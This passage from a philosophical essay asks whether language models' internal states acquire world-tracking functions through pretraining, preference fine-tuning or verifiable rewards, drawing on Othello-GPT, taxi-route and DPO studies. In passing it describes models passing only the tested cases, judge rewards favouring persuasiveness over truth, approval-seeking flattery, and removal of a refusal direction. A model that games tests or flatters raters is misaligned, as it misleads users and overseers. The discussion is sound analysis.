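Attempts to find a general state for truth have gone less well. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires a belief-like state to be accurate and coherent, to be readable in the same way across different subjects, and to be used by the model. According to Millière and Buckner, current methods don't meet this standard. When Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, the probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes may have learned a feature that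 often accompanies truth, such as being a simple affirmative sentence like those on Wikipedia.

A failed probe doesn't prove a model lacks the state. A model could also track where Warsaw is without a general marker for truth, as a bee can track nectar without one. The negative result therefore matters more to claims about belief than to claims about functions in particular domains.

In 2025 researchers traced whole chains of internal steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it combined separately stored facts to reach an answer. These results are more detailed than those from Llama 2, and they cover how the model uses information as well as what information is present. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through post-training, so the results can't show what training on prediction alone does.

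### Street maps and orbits

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports that transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan can be near-perfect predictors and still fail to encode the street network. The tests are based on the principle that two routes to the same corner, with the same destination, should leave exactly the same continuations open, while routes to different corners should differ in at least one possible continuation.

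A network trained on random routes scored 100% on one version of this test when only the next turn counted, but 50% when the test included longer continuations. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* recounts that small disturbances also led the networks to produce routes that the streets didn't allow.

The two versions of Othello-GPT performed very differently on the same tests. The version trained on generated games recovered the rules of the board, and it still produced nearly perfect games when the researchers replaced its predicted moves with other legal ones. The version trained on championship games failed immediately. It had been trained on far fewer games, and those games covered far fewer kinds of position because strong players make only some of the legal moves.

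In 2026, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* examined the training objective as a possible cause. Its experiments used small transformers that found routes through networks of 100 points with about 97% accuracy. The researchers compared pairs of internal states that led to the same point two steps later through different next steps. In a street network, when a model was trained to predict one token at a time, these states were no more alike than random ones. Their average similarity was 0.005 below the baseline, on a scale where identical states score 1. When training also rewarded the model for predicting the token after next, their similarity rose to 0.214 above the baseline.

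Training to predict one token at a time did make the internal states for some different routes somewhat more similar. States had a similarity of 0.22 when their routes shared both a destination and a next position, compared with 0.03 for unrelated routes. But these measurements compare all the activations at once, and a network could represent location along one direction while the states differed in every other way. Low similarity is therefore weaker evidence that a network lacks a map than impossible routes are.

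*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) introduces another kind of test, the inductive-bias probe. The researchers give a trained model a small amount of information about a new task and see how it extrapolates. One model had learned to predict the orbits of planets well. If it had learned something like Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough for it to work out the right forces, but it didn't extrapolate that way.

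In Othello, the models extrapolated according to the set of legal next moves, tending to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A sceptic could therefore propose that the states' function is to track which tokens can come next, and that the board is only our description of them.

The interventions make this proposal hard to accept for the whole network. Changing the owner of a single disc changes the predictions in the way the rules require, which couldn't happen if the network held only a list of legal moves. The two results are compatible if the middle layers track individual squares to work out the legal moves, and the legal moves are what the model most readily carries over to a new task. In that case the model would track squares as a means of predicting tokens, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires.

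### Does a patchy model count against a function?

Later studies of Othello-GPT suggest that the network learned many local rules for working out the board, rather than a single tidy procedure. Millière and Buckner report that these rules, a "bag of heuristics", sometimes conflict but together give a reliable result. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* puts the number of rules in the thousands and suggests that this may make the network's behaviour less like thought.

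Relying on an untidy set of rules doesn't make the network's states less likely to have functions. Natural selection often produces untidy mechanisms too. People, for example, judge distance by sight using a mixture of cues that can disagree. On a selected-effects theory, whether the states have the function of tracking the board depends on whether the rules' output matched the board and whether training kept the rules for that reason. In the network trained on generated games, the output matched the board very closely.

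The street maps are harder to defend because they matched the real street plan poorly. Sperm have a function that they rarely perform, and a defender could say the same of the network's states. But enough past sperm fertilized eggs to explain why there are sperm now. To say that the network's states have the function of tracking the street plan but perform it badly, a defender needs some reason to think that they tracked it well enough during training to reduce the loss. Without such a reason, anyone could use the same reply to defend any claim about function against any evidence.

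The Manhattan results suggest a more modest function than representing a map. A network that always handles the next turn correctly, but often goes wrong over longer stretches, may have states whose function is to track which turns are possible from the current position. If that function involves the world at all, it would still concern the streets.

Where the failures occur also matters. Ordinary taxi routes contain few of the detours that the researchers imposed, so mistakes on detours added little or nothing to the network's training loss. Natural selection likewise leaves animals with weaknesses in situations their ancestors seldom met. We should expect such failures whatever the states are for, so mistakes on familiar material are more informative. If a network's worst predictions on ordinary games came when a probe read the wrong board from its states, that would be evidence that the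 accuracy of those states had affected the loss.

### Was there ever a board?

Coelho Mollo and Millière treat Othello-GPT as their clearest example of a function that pretraining created. In the 2025 version of their paper, they argue that whether the model's internal states are accurate depends on "the actual game state" and not merely on linguistic patterns.

But the moves and rules together completely determine the state of the game. Li and colleagues note that it is easy to write a program that computes the board from the moves. An internal state that tracks the board therefore tracks a property of the text, though a complicated one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also questions whether Othello shows that a network has a model of the world, since the rules amount to "a kind of language" in which some moves are grammatical and others aren't.

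The generated games had no players or discs, but the program must have kept some record of the position in order to choose legal moves. That record was outside the transcripts and helped to cause them, so in a limited sense there was a board. But unless the program malfunctioned, the record always matched the position the moves implied. Training therefore never gave the network a case where tracking the record would have led to different predictions from tracking the text.

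People played the championship games on physical or on-screen boards, but the evidence that the network trained on those games tracks the board is much weaker. Nonlinear probes of this network were wrong about at least 9.4% of squares, and the network predicted illegal moves over 5% of the time and failed on unexpected moves. The best evidence of an internal board therefore comes from the network trained on generated games, which nobody had played. An accurate transcript determines the position in both kinds of game, and there were almost 180 times as many generated games, so the difference probably has more to do with the amount and variety of the data than with whether people played the games.

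When Li and colleagues altered the network's activations to change a disc, later layers tended to restore the reading that agreed with the transcript. We would expect this whether the states' function is to agree with the transcript or with the board. Othello can't separate these possibilities because the transcript always describes the board correctly.

A chess player who follows a game from its notation seems to think about the position, not the letters and numbers, even with no board in the room. A defender might compare the network to such a player, but the player has learned in other ways what the notation is for. And if the network tracks an abstract position that the moves fully determine, its success doesn't depend on how things are outside the text. Tracking that position would be a far more sophisticated function than counting which moves follow which, but it wouldn't be world-involving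 in the sense at issue.

As with the Othello board, the contents of the chest in the text adventure mostly follow from what the text has said and how the game works. But the sentence "It was raining in Warsaw" can be false, and no number of sentences about Warsaw logically determines where the city is. Because writers can be mistaken, a state that tracks the weather will sometimes disagree with one that tracks reports of the weather. The hidden machines of Shai and colleagues are closer to the weather example than Othello is, since their tokens often leave the hidden state uncertain. However, Shai and colleagues compared the network's states with the ideal belief about the hidden state, not with the hidden state itself.

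The Othello results therefore give good support to one part of the argument from pre-training, since they show that training to predict tokens can produce an organised set of states that track an unobserved variable and that the network uses. They don't show that such states have the function of tracking anything beyond the text.

### Testing selection itself

To find out why training kept a state, researchers have to look at training. One approach is to save copies of a network at many stages and measure, at each stage t, how much the loss rises when they remove the state:

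contribution at t = loss without the state − loss with it

In the umbrella example, this contribution is the 0.368 nats by which the weather state lowers the loss. Selection should produce a pattern in which the state grows stronger during the periods when its contribution is positive, and the contribution comes from the state's match with the weather.

Shai and colleagues examined a network at several points in training and found that the pattern of ideal beliefs emerged gradually, and that the network's loss was lower when the pattern was more faithful. We would expect this if training selected the pattern because it helped with prediction. But many things improve together as a network trains, so the pattern could become more faithful as the loss fell even if one did not depend on the other.

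A stronger test would be to make the state useless for prediction halfway through training. Researchers could switch to text in which the context still reveals the weather but the weather no longer affects any later words. If training had been keeping the state because it helped with prediction, the state should fade, especially with weight decay. If it stayed as strong as before, it was probably a side effect of something else.

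*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* already reports an experiment of roughly this kind. The researchers kept the task the same but changed what training rewarded, and the network's states changed too. This is good evidence that the objective shapes which states training produces, but it doesn't show whether the function of those states is to track streets or tokens.

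An experiment on that question would need a world that can differ from the text about it. Researchers could simulate a town's weather and residents who write about it, some of them often wrong. The researchers would know each day's true weather and what each resident believed and wrote. They could vary how often residents made mistakes, and whether residents made the same ones, to find out when a network develops a state that follows the weather and when it develops one that follows the reports. They could then check whether the first kind of state lowered the loss because it matched the weather.

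The experiment could show that a state was useful for prediction because it matched the weather. But a sceptic who thinks that only the text can select a model's states could accept that result and still deny that the state has the function of tracking the weather.

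## Does preference fine-tuning add functions that prediction cannot give?

In pretraining, the text alone determines how the weights change. In preference fine-tuning, the same two answers change the model in opposite ways depending on which one people prefer. If they prefer an answer because it is true, a fact about the world affects training even though the model doesn't have to predict any text that reports it.

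Coelho Mollo and Millière build their argument from post-training on this difference. They imagine a model that can already follow instructions. Judges rank pairs of answers only by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, and training then makes the more accurate answers more probable. Some internal states help the model produce accurate answers because they carry information about the world, and training keeps them for that reason. Such a state's success depends on the facts, so on a selected-effects theory it has the function of tracking them. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that because the function comes from this history, a base model that happened to reach exactly the same weights by prediction alone would lack any functions the fine-tuned model got from its fine-tuning.

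Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, make a related argument that fine-tuning for truthfulness can turn a model's states into beliefs by giving them a new standard of correctness. Truth is the standard for belief but not for imagination. Someone who believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is mistaken if they aren't, while someone who only imagines it makes no mistake. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a base model's states represent the world. They still deny that truth is the standard for those states, because a simpler and less accurate representation would fulfil its function if it made the text easier to learn.

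That contrast is probably too sharp. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* observes that a system may track the truth as a means to a different goal, and in fine-tuning, too, accuracy is only a means of producing the answer that raters prefer. The important change is that a popular falsehood no longer helps the model just because it is popular, if the raters know it is false.

### From a comparison to a change in the weights

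The best-known method of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers use people's comparisons of answers to train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. The language model then writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Because the reward model does the scoring, training can reward answers that no person has read.

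Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the second network. Their method trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with this loss for each pair of answers:

L = −log σ(β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)])

Here x is the question, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave that answer before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls when π/π₀ rises for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that this method still learns a reward model, since β log(π/π₀) serves as a score.

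When each answer is a single word, the update for the last layer is simple:

change in weight to the preferred answer = η × β × (1 − s) × activation

The number s is the current value of σ in the loss, and the weight to the rejected answer changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has learned from careless text to answer "Sydney" 70% of the time and "Canberra" 30% of the time when asked for the capital of Australia. Before the first update, π and π₀ are equal, so s is 0.5. Let β be 0.1, with a single pattern active at a strength of 2 and a learning rate η of 1, which is unrealistically large but makes the change easy to see. Each weight then changes by 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1.

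Now give the same pair of answers to a rater who thinks that the capital is Sydney:

| | Before the update | Rater prefers "Canberra" | Rater prefers "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in weight to "Canberra" | | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Change in weight to "Sydney" | | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Probability of "Canberra" | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.673 |

The loss falls by the same amount in both cases. The update depends on the label, so the actual capital matters only if it affects the rater's choice.

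Preference fine-tuning still differs from prediction. Suppose that many raters compare these two answers and 60% of them prefer "Canberra". A model that learned to predict their choices from a list would give "Canberra" a probability of 60%. The preference loss is lowest when the model's original odds of "Canberra" are multiplied by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), which is about 58 when β is 0.1. This raises the odds from 3:7 to about 25:1, or a probability of 96%. If 60% of the raters prefer "Sydney" instead, the probability of "Canberra" falls below 1%. Preference fine-tuning can therefore turn a modest majority into near certainty, whether or not the majority is right. Rafailov and colleagues want something like this, because a model should know about a misconception that half of all people share without asserting it in half of its answers.

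*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that fine-tuning works in much the same way as pretraining but on more specialised data, so language models learn to predict tokens "from start to finish". The preference loss doesn't fit that description. If a model gives 96% probability to an answer that 60% of people favour, that probability is not an estimate of how often people say it. But it doesn't follow that the model's states have the function of tracking the truth.

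### Facts or raters' beliefs?

The case of the mistaken rater suggests that fine-tuning selects states for tracking what raters think. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* takes this view and also applies it to the beliefs people express in text.

Cojocariu argues that the model is linked to the world only through the rater, who compares a piece of text with what she believes. She may know a good deal about the world, but the model receives only a single number, which makes similar text more or less probable. A frog goes hungry when its own visual system misleads it, whereas in fine-tuning the rater has the contact with the world and training changes the model, which has none.

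It can't matter much that the signal in preference fine-tuning is a single number. Conditioning and natural selection can also give functions, though a conditioned animal may find out only whether it got food, and natural selection depends on little more than which organisms survived and reproduced. The separation between judge and learner isn't decisive either. Shepherds bred sheepdogs by keeping the ones they judged to be good at herding. They must sometimes have kept the wrong dog, but a sheepdog's way of circling a flock still has the function of controlling sheep, and not merely of winning shepherds' approval, because how well the dogs herded explains most of the shepherds' judgments.

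A model's states can therefore have the function of tracking the truth even if the signal that gives them that function is fallible. If raters usually preferred true answers because they were true, an occasional mistaken label wouldn't change that function. Hofweber and colleagues mention the objection that human feedback connects a model only to what raters believe, and note that a similar worry arises about perception, which may connect us only to how things appear.

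The comparison with perception is limited because an animal that trusts a misleading appearance often suffers for it later, whereas nothing in fine-tuning corrects the rater's choice afterwards. If every rater shares a misconception, training rewards the model for expressing it. The case for a truth-tracking function is stronger if developers check labels against reliable sources and discard the bad ones, or retrain a model when its users discover errors, because selection then includes corrections that depend on more than the first rater's opinion.

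The kind of mistakes raters make also matters. Suppose they choose the true answer 95% of the time. If their mistakes are random and nothing in a question predicts them, a state that tracks the facts will match 95% of the labels, and no other state can be expected to do better. If instead all the raters are wrong about the same 5% of questions, a state that tracks their beliefs will match every label. Training can favour tracking beliefs over facts only in the second case, and only if the shared mistakes form a pattern the model can learn. The objection is therefore most convincing for popular misconceptions, and much less so for subjects in which people err independently or look up the answer.

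Even if the objection succeeds, fine-tuning gives the model's states a function that involves the world, because what raters believe is a fact outside the text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* and Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree about which part of the world fine-tuning makes the states track. This is still a large disagreement for most purposes, because a model whose states track approval has no internal standard by which a flattering falsehood is a mistake.

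Williams proposes an experiment in which researchers would change a model's activations to match more closely either the real pairing of countries and capitals or the pattern in which the words occur together. The two differ because text probably pairs "Australia" with "Sydney", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos", more often than with the real capitals. If the model relies on the real pairing, the first change should improve its performance more. Better performance means more probable continuations for a base model, and more truthful answers for a model fine-tuned on human feedback.

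We could add a third candidate, the pairing that the raters believe in, but scoring by truth would favor the real pairing from the start, and scoring by approval would favor the raters' pairing. To choose a measure, we would have to decide what fine-tuning selected for, which is what we wanted to find out. It would be more informative to vary the raters' mistakes during training and see which states grow stronger.

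### If labels can do it, why not text?

Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars. The model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air, although the near-vacuum there is lethal. According to Cojocariu, its associations would begin to shift only when text by the settlers entered its training. The settlers' ratings would also shift them. If settlers rejected the advice because it would kill them, training on those ratings would make it less probable, even if none of them ever wrote about Martian air. In both cases, people find out what Mars is like, and what they then write or choose changes the weights.

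This suggests a parity argument, which runs as follows:

1. Labels can give a state the function of tracking a fact if the people who supplied them had checked the fact.
2. Text by people who had checked the fact affects the weights by a similar route. The fact shapes what they believe, their beliefs shape what they write, and their words determine the update.
3. So text by such people can give a state that function too.

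The argument challenges anyone who accepts that fine-tuning can give internal states world-involving functions but denies that base models have them. For someone who is sure that text about Canberra can't give a state the function of tracking Canberra, the argument is instead a reason to doubt that preference labels can.

One answer is that labels contrast true answers with false ones, whereas a body of text supplies only examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly distinguish supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers to show the model what to do, from preference fine-tuning, which teaches it to tell better responses from worse.

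But prediction involves contrast too. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 30% and "Sydney" 70%, and the document says "Canberra". The target minus the probability is +0.7 for "Canberra" and −0.7 for "Sydney", so training pushes one up and the other down by the same amount, as it does when a rater compares them. The two kinds of training differ in how much of the contrast is due to truth. When judges rank two equally fluent answers only for accuracy, only accuracy separates the winner from the loser. In ordinary prediction, grammar, topic and style rule out most of the alternatives, and only a few words in a passage depend on a particular fact. Accuracy therefore has a much larger share in what the preference loss rewards, at least in this toy case, though real raters also respond to tone, length and helpfulness. But a small share may be enough for a function, since many traits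 with clear functions make only a small difference to an animal's chances of survival.

Another answer is that preference fine-tuning adds feedback on what the model itself has written. The training text was complete before the model made its first prediction, so it can't include corrections of mistakes that only this model makes. If the model invents a book and credits it to a real author, a rater can reject that answer. This resembles trial and error, and it fits accounts such as Shea's, on which functions come from feedback about a system's own behaviour. But preference fine-tuning doesn't require feedback on the model's own answers. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers would often like to reuse public collections of comparisons, and those may contain answers from other models. It would be strange if a label could give the model's states a function only when that model had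 written the answers.

I think a better answer is that accuracy labels and ordinary text differ in what counts as a mistake. A judge who is supposed to rank answers for accuracy but prefers "Sydney" has made an error, and a developer who notices it will want to remove the label. The developer has no such reason to remove a novel about a city that doesn't exist, because the novelist hasn't made an error. Departures from the truth are noise in accuracy labels, but in a large body of text they are often part of what the model is supposed to learn. This explains why a base model as a whole has the task of matching text even if most of the text is true.

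This answer would not apply to text that developers had chosen for its accuracy. Hofweber and colleagues accept this, arguing that a model's states may have the function of being truthful if developers train it on true text by design, but not if the text is true only by accident.

"By accident" can mean two things here. The writers might have made a lucky guess, in which case the facts don't explain what they wrote. Or the writers might have checked their facts, while the developers collected the text for its good prose and didn't care whether it was true. In the second case, the writers wrote "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital. A theory that derives functions from designers' purposes can treat the two cases alike. A selected-effects theory has less reason to, because it bases functions on what explains the selection, not on what anyone intended.

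Instruction tuning is a useful test of these answers. Developers train a model to predict good responses to example instructions. The update has the same form as in pretraining, and there is no rejected answer. But if careful people write and check the responses, a false statement among them is an error that the developers would want to correct. If instruction tuning can give a model's states the function of tracking facts, then neither the preference loss nor an explicit contrast is necessary, and the function comes from the standards used to write and check the responses. If it can't, a defender of the argument from post-training has to explain why adding a wrong answer to each right one would give the states that function.

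The parity argument therefore makes the difference between pretraining and fine-tuning a matter of degree for the states inside a model. It also makes it hard to hold, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do, that pretraining alone can provide world-tracking functions only in domains with strict formal rules. If a few hundred raters' knowledge of capital cities can give a state the function of tracking capitals, the knowledge of the many thousands of people who write about them should help give it that function too.

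### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with an automatic check. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes this as replacing the learned reward model with a verification function. In the simplest version, an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches a stored correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the function may run the model's program on a set of tests. According to *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), these rewards have produced strong results in mathematical reasoning and programming because they are reliable and the model can't directly manipulate them.

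Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right, so the average reward is 0.25. In a simple form of the method, training strengthens each right attempt in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and weakens each wrong one in proportion to 0.25. This is closer to natural selection than pretraining is, because the model actually makes the competing attempts, whereas the rivals in pretraining are hypothetical. Each attempt has its own activations, and training favours the patterns active in the successful ones.

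An automatic check doesn't always remove human opinion, because somebody has to supply the stored answers. If the stored answer for the capital of Australia is "Sydney", training will reward "Sydney" every time. Matching a stored answer is then much like satisfying a very consistent rater, so the objection about beliefs still applies.

Unlike a rater's judgment, a test of whether a program sorts a list correctly depends on what happens when a computer runs the program, and the result may surprise everyone involved. But a person still decides what to test, so a program that handled only the tested cases would earn the full reward. Gaps in the tests therefore raise the same question as the raters' misconceptions did earlier. If such shortcuts were common during training, the internal states behind them might have only the function of getting programs through the tests. If passing the tests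 nearly always required a working program, there is a good case that the states have the function of tracking how programs behave.

A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody even has to choose test cases. A reward based on its output doesn't depend on what mathematicians believe or on how people usually write. A state that helps a model find valid proofs could therefore have a function that goes well beyond tracking which tokens occur together. But the text of a proof and the rules together determine whether it is valid, just as a list of moves determines the position in Othello. Unless mathematical facts count as part of the world, using a proof checker makes the reward independent of raters' beliefs without making it depend on facts about the world, such as the location of a city or the weather.

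Most of what people ask language models has no such check. *Soft-SVeRL* proposes learned verification for tasks where exact reference answers are unavailable or insufficient. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) has a model answer questions about the quality of a response and turns its judgements into rewards. The judging model may be the one being trained. The paper warns that badly chosen questions could reward "persuasiveness or conformity over truthfulness". These methods again base the reward on opinion, now a model's instead of a person's, so the reward can depend on the facts only through what that model learned from people.

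With tools, training can check a model against facts that no text settles. Suppose a model must find out why a server has stopped responding. It can run commands and read the results, and it gets a reward only if the server starts working again, so the reward doesn't depend on a rater's beliefs. The cause may be a full disk even if everyone on the support team blames the network. In that case, a state that tracks the disk helps the model succeed because the disk really is full, while a state that tracked the team's opinion would fail. If training keeps the first state for this reason, that state has a world-involving function by any standard that allows functions to come from learning.

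Coelho Mollo and Millière see a similar development in robotics. Recent models such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn from images, language, the robot's bodily states and records of its actions together. They suggest that training keeps some of these models' internal states because those states help to choose actions that produce the right result in the world. The parity argument still applies if training only copies recorded actions, since a recording is another kind of example, but a robot whose reward depends on the success or failure of its own movements is closer to the frog. Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask what has the content in a system that combines a language model with memory and tools. In the server example, a command that measures free space does some of the tracking, and the state inside the language model may have only the function of reading the command's output correctly.

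## Is fine-tuning too small a change to make the difference?

Grindrod thinks it would be odd if fine-tuning decided whether a language model's internal states are about anything. People ask the question only because these systems are so good with language, and most of that ability comes from pretraining. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it had not been fine-tuned, yet it outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks. Grindrod calls fine-tuning a "relatively marginal procedure", and developers had used it for years. Grindrod argues that we should expect content to come from whatever made these systems worth asking about, without claiming that a system must perform well before its states can have content.

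In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald raise a similar difficulty about the words a model produces. They argue that a model's sentence can inherit its meaning from human text, much as a photocopied page about Shakespeare still refers to him. Even a new sentence can inherit meaning this way, because the model takes its words from meaningful text and is sensitive to what makes that text intelligible. A model trained on gibberish would write gibberish. Pretraining alone gives a model this sensitivity, and models trained without human feedback produce apparently meaningful text. They therefore object to accounts on which human feedback makes a radical difference.

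Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs and whether its states have content are separate questions. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive output without having such states. Fine-tuning could add little to a model's abilities and still change what counts as success for it.

That seems right about the size of the change. If breeders who had selected hens for plumage began selecting for egg-laying instead, the first generation under the new rule would look much like the last under the old one, but selection would already favour a different trait. The reply is also consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's remark, since their account explains how a base model's words could mean something even if none of its internal states did.

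Part of Grindrod's worry remains. We attribute content to a state partly to explain what a system does. If a base model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, and its fine-tuned successor uses the same state to do so, it is hard to see what we would explain by attributing content to that state only in the second model. How serious this problem is depends on how much fine-tuning changes a model, and that amount has changed since Grindrod wrote.

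### How much training now comes after pretraining

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers mainly scaled up pretraining from 2018 to 2023, by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of pretrained models. The industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training. It adds that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, which may shift the balance back toward pretraining.

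The largest developers don't usually publish how they divide their compute between pretraining and later training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the software company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the base model. The post concludes that leading laboratories in general do the same, but one coding model is weak evidence for that.

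Any such share also depends on whether it is measured in calculations, chip time or money. Epoch AI, which estimates the costs of AI development, assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed during pretraining and only 5% to 20% during reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same number of calculations takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. A developer could therefore spend the same amount of money on both stages while doing half as many calculations in reinforcement learning.

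Research on how best to divide a fixed budget doesn't give a single answer either. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits mathematical laws to training runs and concludes that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified model of training, in which pretraining gets the largest share and reinforcement learning's share rises and then falls.

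The boundary between training stages has also become less clear. Many developers add mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model predicts selected material. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tests several ways of dividing a budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, drawing the problems for both from the same distribution. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) finds that a unified approach does better than separate stages at small and large budgets, while separate stages sometimes do better in between. Developers also filter pretraining text for quality and add text written by other models. If raters' judgments were used to train those models, the raters' standards affect the new model's weights before fine-tuning begins.

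Fine-tuning is therefore no longer a small part of training, at least in the most capable models. But the amount of compute a training stage uses is a poor measure of how much it changes the model. In pretraining, every token is a target, whereas in reinforcement learning a model may generate thousands of tokens and receive a single right-or-wrong grade, which carries at most one bit of information. A stage that uses a lot of compute could still leave most of the model's internal states as they were.

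### What changes inside the model

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, compared the base model Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Each model read a list of what was in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and then had to complete "Box F contains the". Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another, and the researchers found a set of 72 in the base model that performed this task. When they replaced the output of each remaining head with an average, the model still got 66% of the answers right, the same as with all its heads intact.

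The two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82% right. In these versions, the same 72 heads alone got 72% or 73%, nearly nine-tenths of the full score, while random sets of heads got almost nothing right. The 72 heads still passed along the position of the correct box in the text. Fine-tuning had strengthened this existing mechanism and added to it, as the arithmetic models used about 175 heads, a set that roughly included the original 72.

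In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied factual knowledge by giving a model a false sentence, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replacing its activations at one layer and one word with those from a true sentence, such as "The city of Paris is in France". If the model then switched from calling the sentence false to calling it true, that place mattered to its judgment. For Llama 3.1 8B, maps of the places that mattered before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had apparently kept the old representations and developed some new ones.

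Du and colleagues also looked for directions in the activations that separate true statements from false ones. A probe trained on the base model classified the post-trained model's activations for statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for a probe trained on the post-trained model itself. The two models' directions for refusing harmful requests were quite different. The post-trained model refused 98% of such requests. Removing its own refusal direction lowered this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction lowered it only to 95%.

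The results for refusal show that the method can detect a large change when there is one. The results for truth need more caution, because fine-tuning might have preserved only a feature that often accompanies truth. These comparisons establish that many of the states philosophers would most like to interpret are already present, in nearly the same form, before post-training.

The evidence on reasoning is mostly about answers, not states. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

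1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt solves 2% of them with one attempt and about 92% with 128. A model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest stays at 60% however many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, success at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use reasoning that it could already produce.

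Lucky guesses don't explain the result. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model had seemed to solve only after reinforcement learning, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. It also reports that longer training can produce modest improvements in reasoning itself.

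Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that changing a small share of a model's token choices can produce most of the improvement from reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised a small model's success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% by itself. The trained model needed all of its own states to choose those tokens, so the 4% figure doesn't show how much of the mechanism changed.

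Other researchers have found abilities that a pretrained network doesn't show even in repeated attempts. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a network from scratch on puzzles that replace strings of letters according to fixed rules, so they knew exactly what its pretraining had contained. They then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. The hardest puzzles were too long to solve one rule at a time within the space allowed. Even with 1,024 attempts, the pretrained network solved only 17.5% of the test puzzles and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it solved such puzzles reliably within 16 attempts because it had learned to combine rules. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the network could turn "bae" into "a" in a single step.

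These shortcuts were new, although they combined things the model had learned in pretraining. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a smaller effect for agents that use tools. On one set of questions, five became solvable and one stopped being solvable. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a base model can already do, but may add new behaviour near the limit of its abilities. That fits both sets of results. It also allows for the possibility that the much longer training leading developers now use, which Yue and colleagues did not test, adds new behaviour.

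In Yue and colleagues' results, training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model did extend what it could solve, and this training is ordinary next-token prediction. This complicates a simple contrast between prediction and reinforcement, because the stage that rewards success is not always the one that changes a model most.

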